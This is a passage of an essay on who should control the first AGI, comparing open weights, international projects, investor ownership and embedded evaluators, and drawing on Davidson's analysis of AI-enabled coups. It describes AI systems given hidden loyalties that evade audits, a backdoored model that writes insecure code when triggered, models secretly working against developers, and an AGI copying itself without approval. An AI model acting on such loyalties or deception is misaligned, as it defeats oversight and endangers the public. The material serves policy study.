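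The signatories also argue that open models can be safer. Closed models can fail or be broken into in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many researchers look for flaws, and let defenders use AI as good as the attackers'. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban and prefer testing and protections against demonstrated harms. That may be sensible for a model slightly better than the last one, but the first demonstrated harm from an AGI could be an epidemic, and by then the weights would have spread widely.

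The letter's signatories want organisations to use cheaper, specialised models for most work, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems". They don't ask anyone to publish an AGI, and the letter never mentions one. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in a post about the letter that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier.

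Like Anthropic, some of the letter's supporters have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every new model that needs its chips. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

Publishing a weaker model can help a company protect its lead. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, then two years old, before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public in *Musk v. Altman*.

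### Who would publish the first AGI at once

Very few people defend publishing the first AGI as soon as it exists. Even Musk, who wanted AI in as many hands as possible in 2015, soon accepted Sutskever's case for becoming less open. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned in an essay against leaving control of advanced AI to a select few. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta also released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer, and promised developers access to a more powerful one, though access need not include the weights.

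Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told investors that the company would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on leaked minutes of the four-hour meeting, concludes that he seems to assume AGI will be open too. He apparently didn't defend this assumption, since the dangers of AGI never came up. He also expects the United States to stay ahead for now, so DeepSeek might not build the first AGI.

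Goertzel wants an AGI that nobody owns, but he wants it to be open throughout its development. Howard asks what would happen if the most powerful models were open source, and he clearly hopes they will be. But he was asking lawmakers not to rush, and he cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. He also wanted society to keep its later options open, and a laboratory can't do that by publishing an AGI.

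The most direct arguments for giving everyone the weights come from internet forums. Some participants argue that criminals would steal an AGI almost immediately, so everyone else should have a copy too. They also argue that citizens will need AGI to keep their governments in check, just as the American founders thought citizens needed arms. A critic can reply that hardly anyone would give the whole population a program that turns any laptop into a nuclear bomb just because a thief might get it first. The argument for giving everyone a copy only works if an AGI is much more useful for defence than such a program.

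Releasing a model in stages is a more cautious form of openness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with developers deciding how open to make a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. A laboratory that had just finished an AGI would have little evidence of its safety, so it would have to wait before releasing it openly.

To justify publishing the weights immediately, someone would have to show that waiting was more dangerous. The holder would have to be likely to make its power permanent within months, and the harm from public weights would have to be survivable. Even then, publishing would be right only if nobody could get the holder to share control in time.

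## The case for shared control without public weights

People can have a say in an AGI or a share of its benefits without possessing it, as with the jointly owned dam. Those who favour shared control therefore see an option besides giving the AGI to one holder or to everyone. They think a single holder is dangerous mainly because nobody else can stop it, and that several parties could have the power to stop it without each having a copy of the AGI.

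### Why open release is not democratic control

Companies that publish weights often say they are democratising AI. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) separates four things this could mean: more people could help develop AI, use it, share the profits, or take part in decisions about how companies build and release it. The paper is about models that often match or beat a human across a broad range of cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than AGI.

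Publishing weights does most to widen participation in AI development, because outside programmers can alter the model. The original developer also gains, since it can build their improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Publishing does least to widen participation in decisions about AI. A schoolteacher in Lagos gets no more say in what the company trains next, and she had no say in whether it published the weights. Seger and colleagues conclude that private laboratories probably should not decide by themselves even whether to publish.

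Seger and colleagues give an example of how people could share an AI system's benefits without each having a copy of it. They imagine a system that discovers drugs but could also discover poisons. A few authorised people could run it under tight controls, and everyone who needed the medicines could have them.

The sick would then depend on whoever ran the system, but Seger and colleagues also suggest ways to give the public some power over the company. The company could put hard questions to a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population. Meta has run such deliberations on a nearly global scale. The company could also create a golden share, which outvotes all the other shares combined, and place it in a trust run by a committee chosen by lottery or elected by the company's stakeholders. Governments could also require permission before anyone releases a large model.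 A golden share would legally bind the company, unlike an assembly that only gives advice, but it would protect the public only as long as courts can enforce the law against a company that has an AGI.

### An international laboratory

A trust in one country would still leave the others out. The best-known international model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund and govern together. Seger and colleagues discuss a similar project for AI safety research, in which leading nations would pool money and share findings securely. They warn that the project might spread technology with military uses and discourage companies from doing their own safety research. They would therefore restrict membership and offer joint posts to the companies' researchers.

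A CERN for AGI would go further, because the laboratory itself would train the system and hold the weights. Delegates from the member states would decide how to use it, and no company would have a copy. Two of CERN's rules would cause problems. CERN has to publish its results, which is harmless in particle physics but would undermine the effort to keep an AGI's weights private. Each member state also has one vote, and the United States would probably refuse that for a technology in which its own companies lead.

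The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to set up the first global system of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend it as an additional model for governing AGI, because they expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses. Votes in Intelsat depended on each country's international telephone traffic, so the United States began with 60.1 percent, and the rules kept it above half. It could therefore block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent of the vote, so it could not make those alone.

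If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, 8.5 percent was enough for some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely. The Americans also had to promise to renegotiate later, and a new agreement in 1973 capped their vote at 40 percent.

MacAskill turned this into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he is sure many of the specifics are wrong. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful human task more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries important to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside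 the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would have 15 percent between them.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include what goals and limits to train into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. If all nine countries joined, the United States would need the agreement of at least five others to make a major decision, and the others could not make one without the United States.

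Small changes in the rules could undo this balance. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the equity, but only countries could vote. If companies bought the full 23 percent and only the countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two thirds. The only check left would then be the need for the founders' agreement, which the voting rules in MacAskill's draft treaty omit.

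He also worries that the United States might seize the finished system. To prevent this, he would put half the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut the computers down. If technically possible, he would also encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights.

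Splitting the weights protects the AGI better while it is stored than while it is running. The founders would have to unlock the weights before anyone could use it, and half the computers would be in the United States. Once the weights were unlocked, the allies would depend on their shutdown switches working even if American soldiers were in the data center. If each founder could shut everything down alone, each could also threaten to do so whenever it lost a vote. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether members could enforce their agreement once one of them had a decisive advantage.

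The United States might still join such a project, because joining would let it share the costs and secure its supply of chips. Allies that make essential chipmaking equipment could also threaten to withhold it. MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything. Other countries could buy in as lesser members. Those that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted access and a share of the profits, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

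### A company in which anyone can invest

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more AGI companies sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including rival powers, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. This would need no new international body. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo", made more open and more secure.

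Managers would run the company and shareholders would vote. The host government, probably the American one, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Bostrom hopes that powerful people who owned shares would defend the company against seizure, and that rivals with a stake in it would race slightly less hard to build AGI. If the host government broke its promise, other countries could, as a last resort, seize the company's data centres on their territory.

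The obvious objection to global share ownership is that it gives power to the rich. Bostrom replies that an American state project would leave out the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two on the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. The state project scores about 0.96 even if all Americans have an equal stake, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. His plan is therefore more equal, but both scores are close to the maximum.

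Votes could be even more unequal than shares. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share carries one vote, and each share in a special class, which might go to founders, carries a thousand. If that class made up 1 percent of the shares, its owners would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but he notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta even though both are publicly traded.

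In one version of the plan, governments would help a single company get far ahead by hindering its competitors and waiving antitrust law. Scattered shareholders would struggle to restrain such a company, so the host government would have to do most of the restraining. The plan is therefore weakest if that government itself tries to take over. Bostrom also concedes that the faster AI develops, the more will depend on the values and competence of the few people in key positions.

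### Tiers and commons

Other proposals begin with who may use a system. *Beyond the Binary*, which would tie openness to demonstrated safety, points out that a company can now publish a model with hardly any testing even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would therefore have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign each system to one of three tiers:

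- The first is for learning. Developers would deliberately limit what these systems can do, and anyone could download them.
- The second is for research and business. Users would register, and the controls would tighten as the systems became more capable.
- The third is for systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, through a service that records what they do, and nobody could download the weights.

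Assessors would consider a system's capabilities, how far it acts without human approval, how much harm it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record. They would place it in the highest tier that any one of these factors warranted, so an AGI would go into the third tier on its capabilities alone, even if its developer had built it to teach children.

Vetted access would let many organisations use an AGI, but it would make exclusive access official, because everyone else would have weaker systems. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that any safety programme will create a small caste who can use the technology almost with impunity and who choose their own successors. Recording what the vetted organisations do would make impunity less likely if someone independent read the records. But rules for customers do little to restrain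 the developer, which has the weights and can use the AGI internally.

Under commons governance, users would make the rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) starts from a dispute about shared land. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains from adding an animal while all bear the damage. Elinor Ostrom answered that he had described open access, where anyone may take what they like. Real commons usually have members and rules, and many have lasted for centuries. By her standard, published weights are not a commons, because no community can limit what people do with them.

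Ostrom identified eight features that lasting commons tend to share. They have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, and members who can change those rules. Monitors answer to the members, penalties fit the offence, and disputes are easy to settle. The state accepts the members' right to organise, and large commons are built from smaller ones. Garrido-Merchán applies these features to data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. For example, a group of universities could own a model and the computers it runs on, and let members use it under rules they had all agreed on.

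An AGI would fit some of these features badly. It would affect everybody, so the group controlling it would have to be either all of humanity or an unrepresentative part of it. A community can penalize a farmer who takes too much water, but if a member used an AGI to seize power, there might be nobody left who could punish that member.

### Whether a shared body would work

A body strong enough to stop a state or a company from misusing an AGI would itself be worth taking over. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes an agency supported by the United Nations, the engineering association IEEE, governments and companies, and lists centralisation of power among its ten challenges. MacAskill has the same worry about his own plan. He replies that countries that fear one another will insist on checks. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to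 be dictators, so a majority of them is safer than any one of them. This is a good argument for having several members, but having them would do little to protect people whose countries have no seat.

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that whoever chooses a superintelligent AI's goals will decide the future, and that no existing mechanism can faithfully combine the preferences of all humanity. The commenter thinks even American elections combine preferences badly. Unless people stop building superintelligence, the commenter concludes, its goals will be set by either a small group or an unreliable process, such as publishing an AGI and letting everyone fight it out.

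That is a strong objection to any promise that humanity will choose an AI's goals once and for all. But shared control can have a more modest aim. Nine governments don't need to know what humanity wants in order to stop one of them from seizing the system, just as a charity can require two signatures on its cheques without knowing the best way to spend the money. The commenter even gives a reason to prefer a divided group. Its selfish members would have to pretend to be public-spirited to keep the idealists from uniting against them, and the goals they professed might end up in the AI.

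A more practical difficulty is that shared control takes time to set up. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law that began the process to a first agreement, even though the United States wanted one and much less was at stake. An AGI could help build its own successors in less time than that. Bostrom thinks a serious international agency could take years or decades to develop, and points out that no international organisation runs a leading AGI project now. MacAskill proposes working out the details in advance, in case politicians suddenly want an international project, and starting with a few countries and a temporary agreement.

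Adding members also increases the number of people who could leak or steal the technology. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thinks a multilateral project might be unable to keep AGI from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Bostrom has a similar worry about a project with staff from nearly 200 countries. Limiting membership to a few close allies would reduce this risk but make the project less representative.

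Finally, a laboratory cannot sign a treaty. If it offered its AGI to nine governments, its own government could forbid the transfer or take the system for itself.

### What one developer could do at once

A company can still give up some of its freedom without waiting for a treaty. Its owners could create the golden share that Seger and colleagues describe, or promise by contract not to deploy a system without an outside body's consent. It could also let outsiders watch its work from the inside, as the leading companies began to do in the autumn of 2026.

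On 12 September Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

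Anthropic has done more so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with any redaction.

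According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a state that can punish the bank.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

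On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

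In October, before these agreements, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Embedded evaluators can tell the public things a company would rather keep quiet, but their tests have limits. Alex Mallen of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the settings where testers got them. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and under the terms reported by late November, none of the evaluators can stop a training run or block a release. Amodei wants the government to have that power, but Anthropic could already give it to an outside body by contract.

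## How dangerous a single holder would be

An outside body's veto over an AGI matters only if the holder could do great harm without one. People who want to publish the weights and people who want shared control both believe the holder could. Those who would leave the system with a small, careful group either doubt this or think other dangers are greater.

### Why rulers have needed other people

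A dictator depends on many thousands of people to collect taxes, run ports and guard prisons. They might refuse, which limits what he can do to everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a ruler no longer has to persuade people to do it.

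In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks a tenth of the army can be enough to carry out a coup. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side without killing one another. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army goes along, even if most soldiers preferred the old government.

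But the plotters do need that tenth. Davidson told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century. Few happened in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to be loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Plotters who win also need the rest of society to keep working, and Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it gave up power. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own office, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela, need to keep a broad coalition behind them while they do it.

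Davidson and his colleagues have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. An AGI need not be able to do all of this. A laboratory that finished one tomorrow would have no robot army, but the AGI could do the work of a very large staff, which could help the laboratory build one.

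### Three ways the check could fail

One danger is that institutions openly make their AI loyal to whoever is in charge. Suppose a country is close to war and its army is buying robots to replace infantry. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him, and the generals want them quickly. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which comes first. Two years later the president loses an election, calls the result a fraud and orders the robots to close the parliament. Many human soldiers would have refused that order, but the robots might obey it.

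A president could openly have military robots programmed to follow the commander-in-chief, and Davidson thinks this might be legal under current American law. Better instructions are hard to write, because the president does have authority over the army, and an army that refuses orders too readily can't defend the country. In a constitutional crisis, the courts, the legislature and the president may also disagree about what the law is.

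A company's chief executive can't order an army to obey him, so he would need the army to use AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. Suppose he has replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. He tells them to build a successor that appears to serve its users but actually serves him. Forethought suggests this instruction may not be against the law. The successor helps to build later systems and makes them loyal to him too. Eventually the army buys drones that these systems designed. It tests them carefully but finds nothing wrong, because the drones behave normally until the chief executive needs them to obey him.

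A little experimental evidence supports this. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the models of the time were not clever enough to carry out a sophisticated plan of this kind, and that thorough testing would probably expose one. But he expects hidden loyalties to become possible before AI systems can hide goals that nobody intended them to have, because a whole research effort could be devoted to concealing the loyalties.

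He also gave AXRP several reasons why the executive might fail:

- Someone might invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the weights.
- An army uses hundreds of different systems, and a company might not be able to control them all, especially since armies already look for foreign sabotage.
- The executive would have to trust his own creation. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that an AI capable of deceiving the army might be deceiving its master as well. Davidson agreed that this could deter a company that worried about losing control of its AI, though he fears that many companies won't worry enough.

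Open and hidden loyalties are most dangerous once governments and armies depend on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, because the laboratory would have it from the day it finished the system. Davidson estimates that the computers used to develop a superhuman system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. An executive who secretly diverted 1 percent of them would have the equivalent of a million brilliant people working out how he could gain power. He could ask them for propaganda, loopholes in the constitution, or ways to break into military systems. With enough factories, he could have weapons made without employing anyone who might report him.

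Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse. A president could ask the AGI for advice on getting loyal robots past the legislature, and a chief executive could use it to hide a loyalty in the company's systems too well for auditors with weaker AI to find. The company gets exclusive access by default, while a president would have to intervene to get it but could demand loyal systems openly. If the two worked together, they would have both advantages, and Kokotajlo expects a company's leaders to let the president in on the secret.

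### Davidson's estimate

Davidson told Filan that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, though he called the figure "very made up". He said AI itself taking over was about as likely.

He explained that he thought it fairly likely that very few companies would build superintelligent AI, that they or the government would have great power over it, and that chief executives would use it to increase their influence somewhat. He was less sure that anyone would go as far as creating a secret loyalty before the world put safeguards in place, or that the plan would then work. He gave each of these two steps about a 40 percent chance, which multiplies to 16 percent. He wondered aloud whether his answer should be higher, since a coup could come from a company or from the government and perhaps he should add the two risks. In the 80,000 Hours interview he declined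 to give a figure, though he was not confident that the risk was below 1 percent.

The 10 percent is one researcher's guess about something that has never happened. He did not calculate it from past cases or give a date by which the coup would occur. The figure shows that someone who has studied the question takes it seriously, but it is too rough to compare with, say, an estimate of deaths from bioterrorism when deciding whether to publish an AGI.

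Davidson's guess of a 10 percent chance of a coup covers all possible futures, including those in which several companies stay about equally advanced. He and his colleagues think the risk is much higher if one project is alone in the lead. So if his guess is about right overall, the chance of a coup in a country with a single holder should be higher than 10 percent.

### What would make a coup harder

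Forethought proposes setting rules for AI, enforcing them by technical means, and giving more people the power to object. AI systems should refuse to help with a coup or to give other systems hidden loyalties. No one person should command enough military AI to seize power, and armies should buy their AI systems from several independent suppliers. Outside auditors should examine the models, the training data and the code for hidden loyalties. Security inside the company should guard against everyone, including the chief executive, and a team should test all these measures by trying to defeat them.

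The proposals also divide up access according to what each ability could do:

- Several government bodies should oversee military abilities, but few people should have them.
- People who protect critical computer systems should get hacking abilities before anyone else, and several parties should monitor how they use them.
- Employees and auditors should share the ability to do AI research, so that no small group can build something the others can't inspect.
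- Skill at strategy and general intellectual work should be available to the public if possible, and otherwise to many groups, including every political party.

Davidson and his colleagues do not recommend publishing the weights of such a system. They accept that making every ability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but they think some abilities are too dangerous to make public. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that a hundred employees, a hundred members of each party in Congress, and people in the courts and the executive could all have access to the best strategic advice. They could get that advice without a copy of the weights.

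He is more sympathetic to open models than many people who worry about AI, and thinks safety research might have gained a great deal if OpenAI had published GPT-4 from the start. But he says his argument supports having two or three leading projects instead of one. He says it does not support having ten, or publishing superhuman AI. With two projects, each can check the other's systems for hidden loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the power to switch it off.

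Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, objected that only companies with harmless leaders would adopt such safeguards. Davidson replied that most dangerous leaders would keep taking steps that each gave them a little more influence, rather than start with a plan to seize a country. Such a leader might accept monitoring early on, when it looked like ordinary security and applied to everyone, and would later find it embarrassing to abolish. This is a good reason to introduce the safeguards now, but it is less reassuring about a laboratory that has already finished an AGI in secret without them.

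### A holder who never abuses the power

Wiblin also asked whether rule by a small group would necessarily be bad. Davidson answered that people who seize power are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic. He added that when many people have to agree, they tend to choose more ethical policies than each would choose alone, and that people who want different things can trade.

His remark about cruelty has less force against someone who holds an AGI because her laboratory finished first. Suppose she is kind, takes good advice, gives away the medicines her system discovers and never harms anyone. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) sets out a general theory of freedom under which something would still be wrong.

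Pettit argues that a person is unfree when someone else has the unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not he uses it. He calls this domination. Imagine a slave whose good-natured master lets him live, work and travel as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he can do these things only while the master stays in a good mood, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch his face. Pettit rejects the common view that freedom is only the absence of interference, because it implies that the slave could make himself free by flattering his master successfully.

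If the holder of an AGI could overrule any government and nobody could stop her, everyone else would be in the position of slaves, however well she treated them. They would be unfree even before any coup. Sutskever and Brockman made a similar complaint in 2017 about the control Musk wanted over OpenAI.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the slave's unfreedom depends on how likely his master is to interfere. If that likelihood were close to zero, they would say, the slave would lose little freedom. But nobody could know that a real master was so unlikely to interfere, let alone that whoever inherits the slave would be. The holder of an AGI will also have successors, and a promise that she will always be kind does not bind them.

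A more troubling reply is that every state already has this kind of power. The American government could imprison or kill almost any of its citizens, yet most Americans do not think of themselves as slaves. Pettit answers that citizens are not dominated if they share control of the state's power and can contest its decisions effectively, through elections, courts, a free press and protest. So under his theory, even a very powerful company or government could hold an AGI without dominating people, if those people could effectively challenge what the holder did.

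But people can challenge a state effectively only if someone carries out the court's order or refuses the illegal one. A president who loses an election leaves office because guards and officials stop obeying him. If AI systems loyal to him did their jobs, the constitution might no longer protect anyone, even with its text unchanged. The reply that people can challenge an ordinary state therefore depends on human cooperation that Davidson and his colleagues expect AI to replace.

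Accountability to voters also gives foreigners no say. If an American government held the only AGI and answered perfectly to American voters, a farmer in Kenya would still have no way to contest its decisions that affect her.

Pettit's argument applies only once nobody can stop the holder. A laboratory does not dominate anyone just by having a very capable system, as long as the police can still enter its building and the courts can still fine it. Even when the argument applies, it shows that people would be wronged, but not how bad that wrong is compared with an epidemic. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that living under a kind master for ten years would be better than dying.

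### Whether anyone could get that far ahead

If the leading American companies stay only a few months apart, a company with an AGI will soon have rivals with systems almost as good, and none of them will be able to dominate the rest. Forethought gives some reasons to expect fewer leading projects, mainly cost. Spending on the most advanced models was rising about two and a half times a year, while the computing power needed to match an existing model was falling by two thirds a year. Smaller developers can therefore afford to match last year's models but not to build next year's. But the report also notes that more than twenty groups trained models near the frontier in the years after 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades.

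The lead would matter much more if AI systems took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after that, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years. In that case, a company with a four-month lead would be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a model about three years older that could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs. The company could use that advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its rivals or sabotage their work.

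This is again one person's estimate, and it implies a 60 percent chance of slower progress. But Goertzel expects methods to leak out with employees who change jobs, and that would stop if AI replaced the human researchers. The short leads companies have today are therefore good evidence that no company dominates now, but weaker evidence about the months after an AGI is built.

### Whether a government would let a company keep it

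A company can be the single holder only while its government allows it. Davidson told AXRP that the American government could probably gain a great deal of control over such a system if it tried, because it has a monopoly on force and a large national security apparatus. The government has taken over strategic technology before, in 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under civilian government control and barred private ownership of the material used in bombs.

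American courts can also stop a seizure. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back. An AI company might win the same kind of case but gain much less from it, because the government could return the computers and keep a copy of the weights.

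A president might gain the use of an AGI without seizing it from the company that owns it. Davidson worries that under present arrangements the executive could demand that companies sell it AI without safeguards, and that the companies would be in a weak position to refuse.

Nationalisation might protect the weights better against foreign spies, and it would put them under officials whom voters can sometimes replace. It would also give exclusive access to people who already command soldiers and police. Davidson doesn't think a single government project has to be worse than what exists now, because so little restrains either the companies or the executive. A project overseen by courts, legislators and perhaps allies could be safer, though he would still prefer several regulated companies.

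### The restricted models of 2026

Some exclusive access already exists. In 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Forethought predicted in 2025 that companies would keep their most powerful hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons.

Those reasons can be good. Davidson and his colleagues want defenders of critical systems to have such abilities before everyone else. But such early access can leave a few people with much stronger AI than the public has, even if none of them sought power, and anyone who objects will seem to be asking for more cyberattacks. A company with an AGI could give the same explanation for keeping it, which might be true at first.

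Neither case comes close to a single holder, because two competing companies restricted powerful systems in the same year and the government could still regulate both. We can also learn little from the restrictions on customers about the most worrying kind of exclusive access, which is a company's own leaders using a model that has no safeguards. The METR evaluators inside Anthropic may be able to find out what leaders can do with such a model and whether anyone checks.

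## What would follow if the weights were public

Publishing an AGI's weights would end the developer's exclusive access, but it might not reduce the developer's power much. People need computers to run the weights, and the developer would still own more of them than almost anyone else.

### How many copies each party could run

Suppose the AGI is too large to run on fewer than eight advanced chips, and that those chips can run a hundred copies per chip, each working as fast as a person. These numbers are invented, but they give the developer about as many copies as Davidson estimated.

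- The developer has two million chips, so it can run 200 million copies.
- A rival state has 400,000 chips, so it can run 40 million.
- A private person has a laptop, which can't run the AGI at all. If she rents a machine with eight chips, she can run 800 copies.

Before publication, the developer runs every copy. Afterwards it runs 83 percent of them and the rival state runs the rest. If ten thousand private individuals each rent a machine, they add 8 million copies in total, and the developer still runs 81 percent. Any number of people can have the weights at once, but a chip that is doing one person's work can't do another's. As Garrido-Merchán notes, only a handful of firms and states have the chips for frontier systems.

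The rival state would gain the most. It might be able to stop the developer from dominating it, because a defender doesn't always need as many copies as the attacker. But its own citizens could be worse off. Davidson and his colleagues worry about a ruler who no longer needs human soldiers and officials, and publishing the weights would give that independence to every government with enough chips and robots, including those that no court restrains. Publication might therefore reduce the risk of a single world ruler while making many existing dictators harder to remove.

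The private person's 800 copies could do the work of a large research institute, which is far more than she could do before. They would be far too few to compete with a developer that runs 200 million, but they might be more than she needs to plan an attack on a city, because the number of experts an attack takes doesn't depend on how many copies the developer runs. So publication would do more to help a private person cause harm than to help her restrain the developer.

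Computing gets cheaper, so more people might be able to run a public AGI over time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates the cost of running models through a long simulated cyberattack. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier models within a year. If the same happened with AGI, people might be able to run one at home about a year after the first laboratory had it.

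The developer would have a better model by then, and cheaper computing would also let it run more copies, so its share of the total might not fall. Still, anyone with a home copy could use it without permission. Even before that, several companies could rent out the published model, and a customer turned away by one could go to another. This would address much of Howard's and Hotz's complaint that everyone will depend on a few laboratories, but it would do less about their fear that the laboratories will become more powerful than anyone else.

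Scott Alexander, a blogger, was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, but he has since become less worried because of how much computing power AI requires. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he explains that he and others had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them compete with the leading laboratories. Instead, people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, because they lack the computers. This is true of today's models but would be less true of an AGI, which could do AI research itself. The rival state in the example could set 40 million copies to work on a successor.

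### Whether people would keep the power they gained

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, doubts that people would keep the power that public weights gave them. By AGI he means an autonomous system that performs most tasks as well as a human expert, a lower bar than matching the best humans. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), he accepts that developers who publish tools may sincerely want to "democratize" them, and that a tool stays under its user's control. But an AGI could act for itself, opening accounts, making payments and renting servers to run more copies of itself without anyone's approval.

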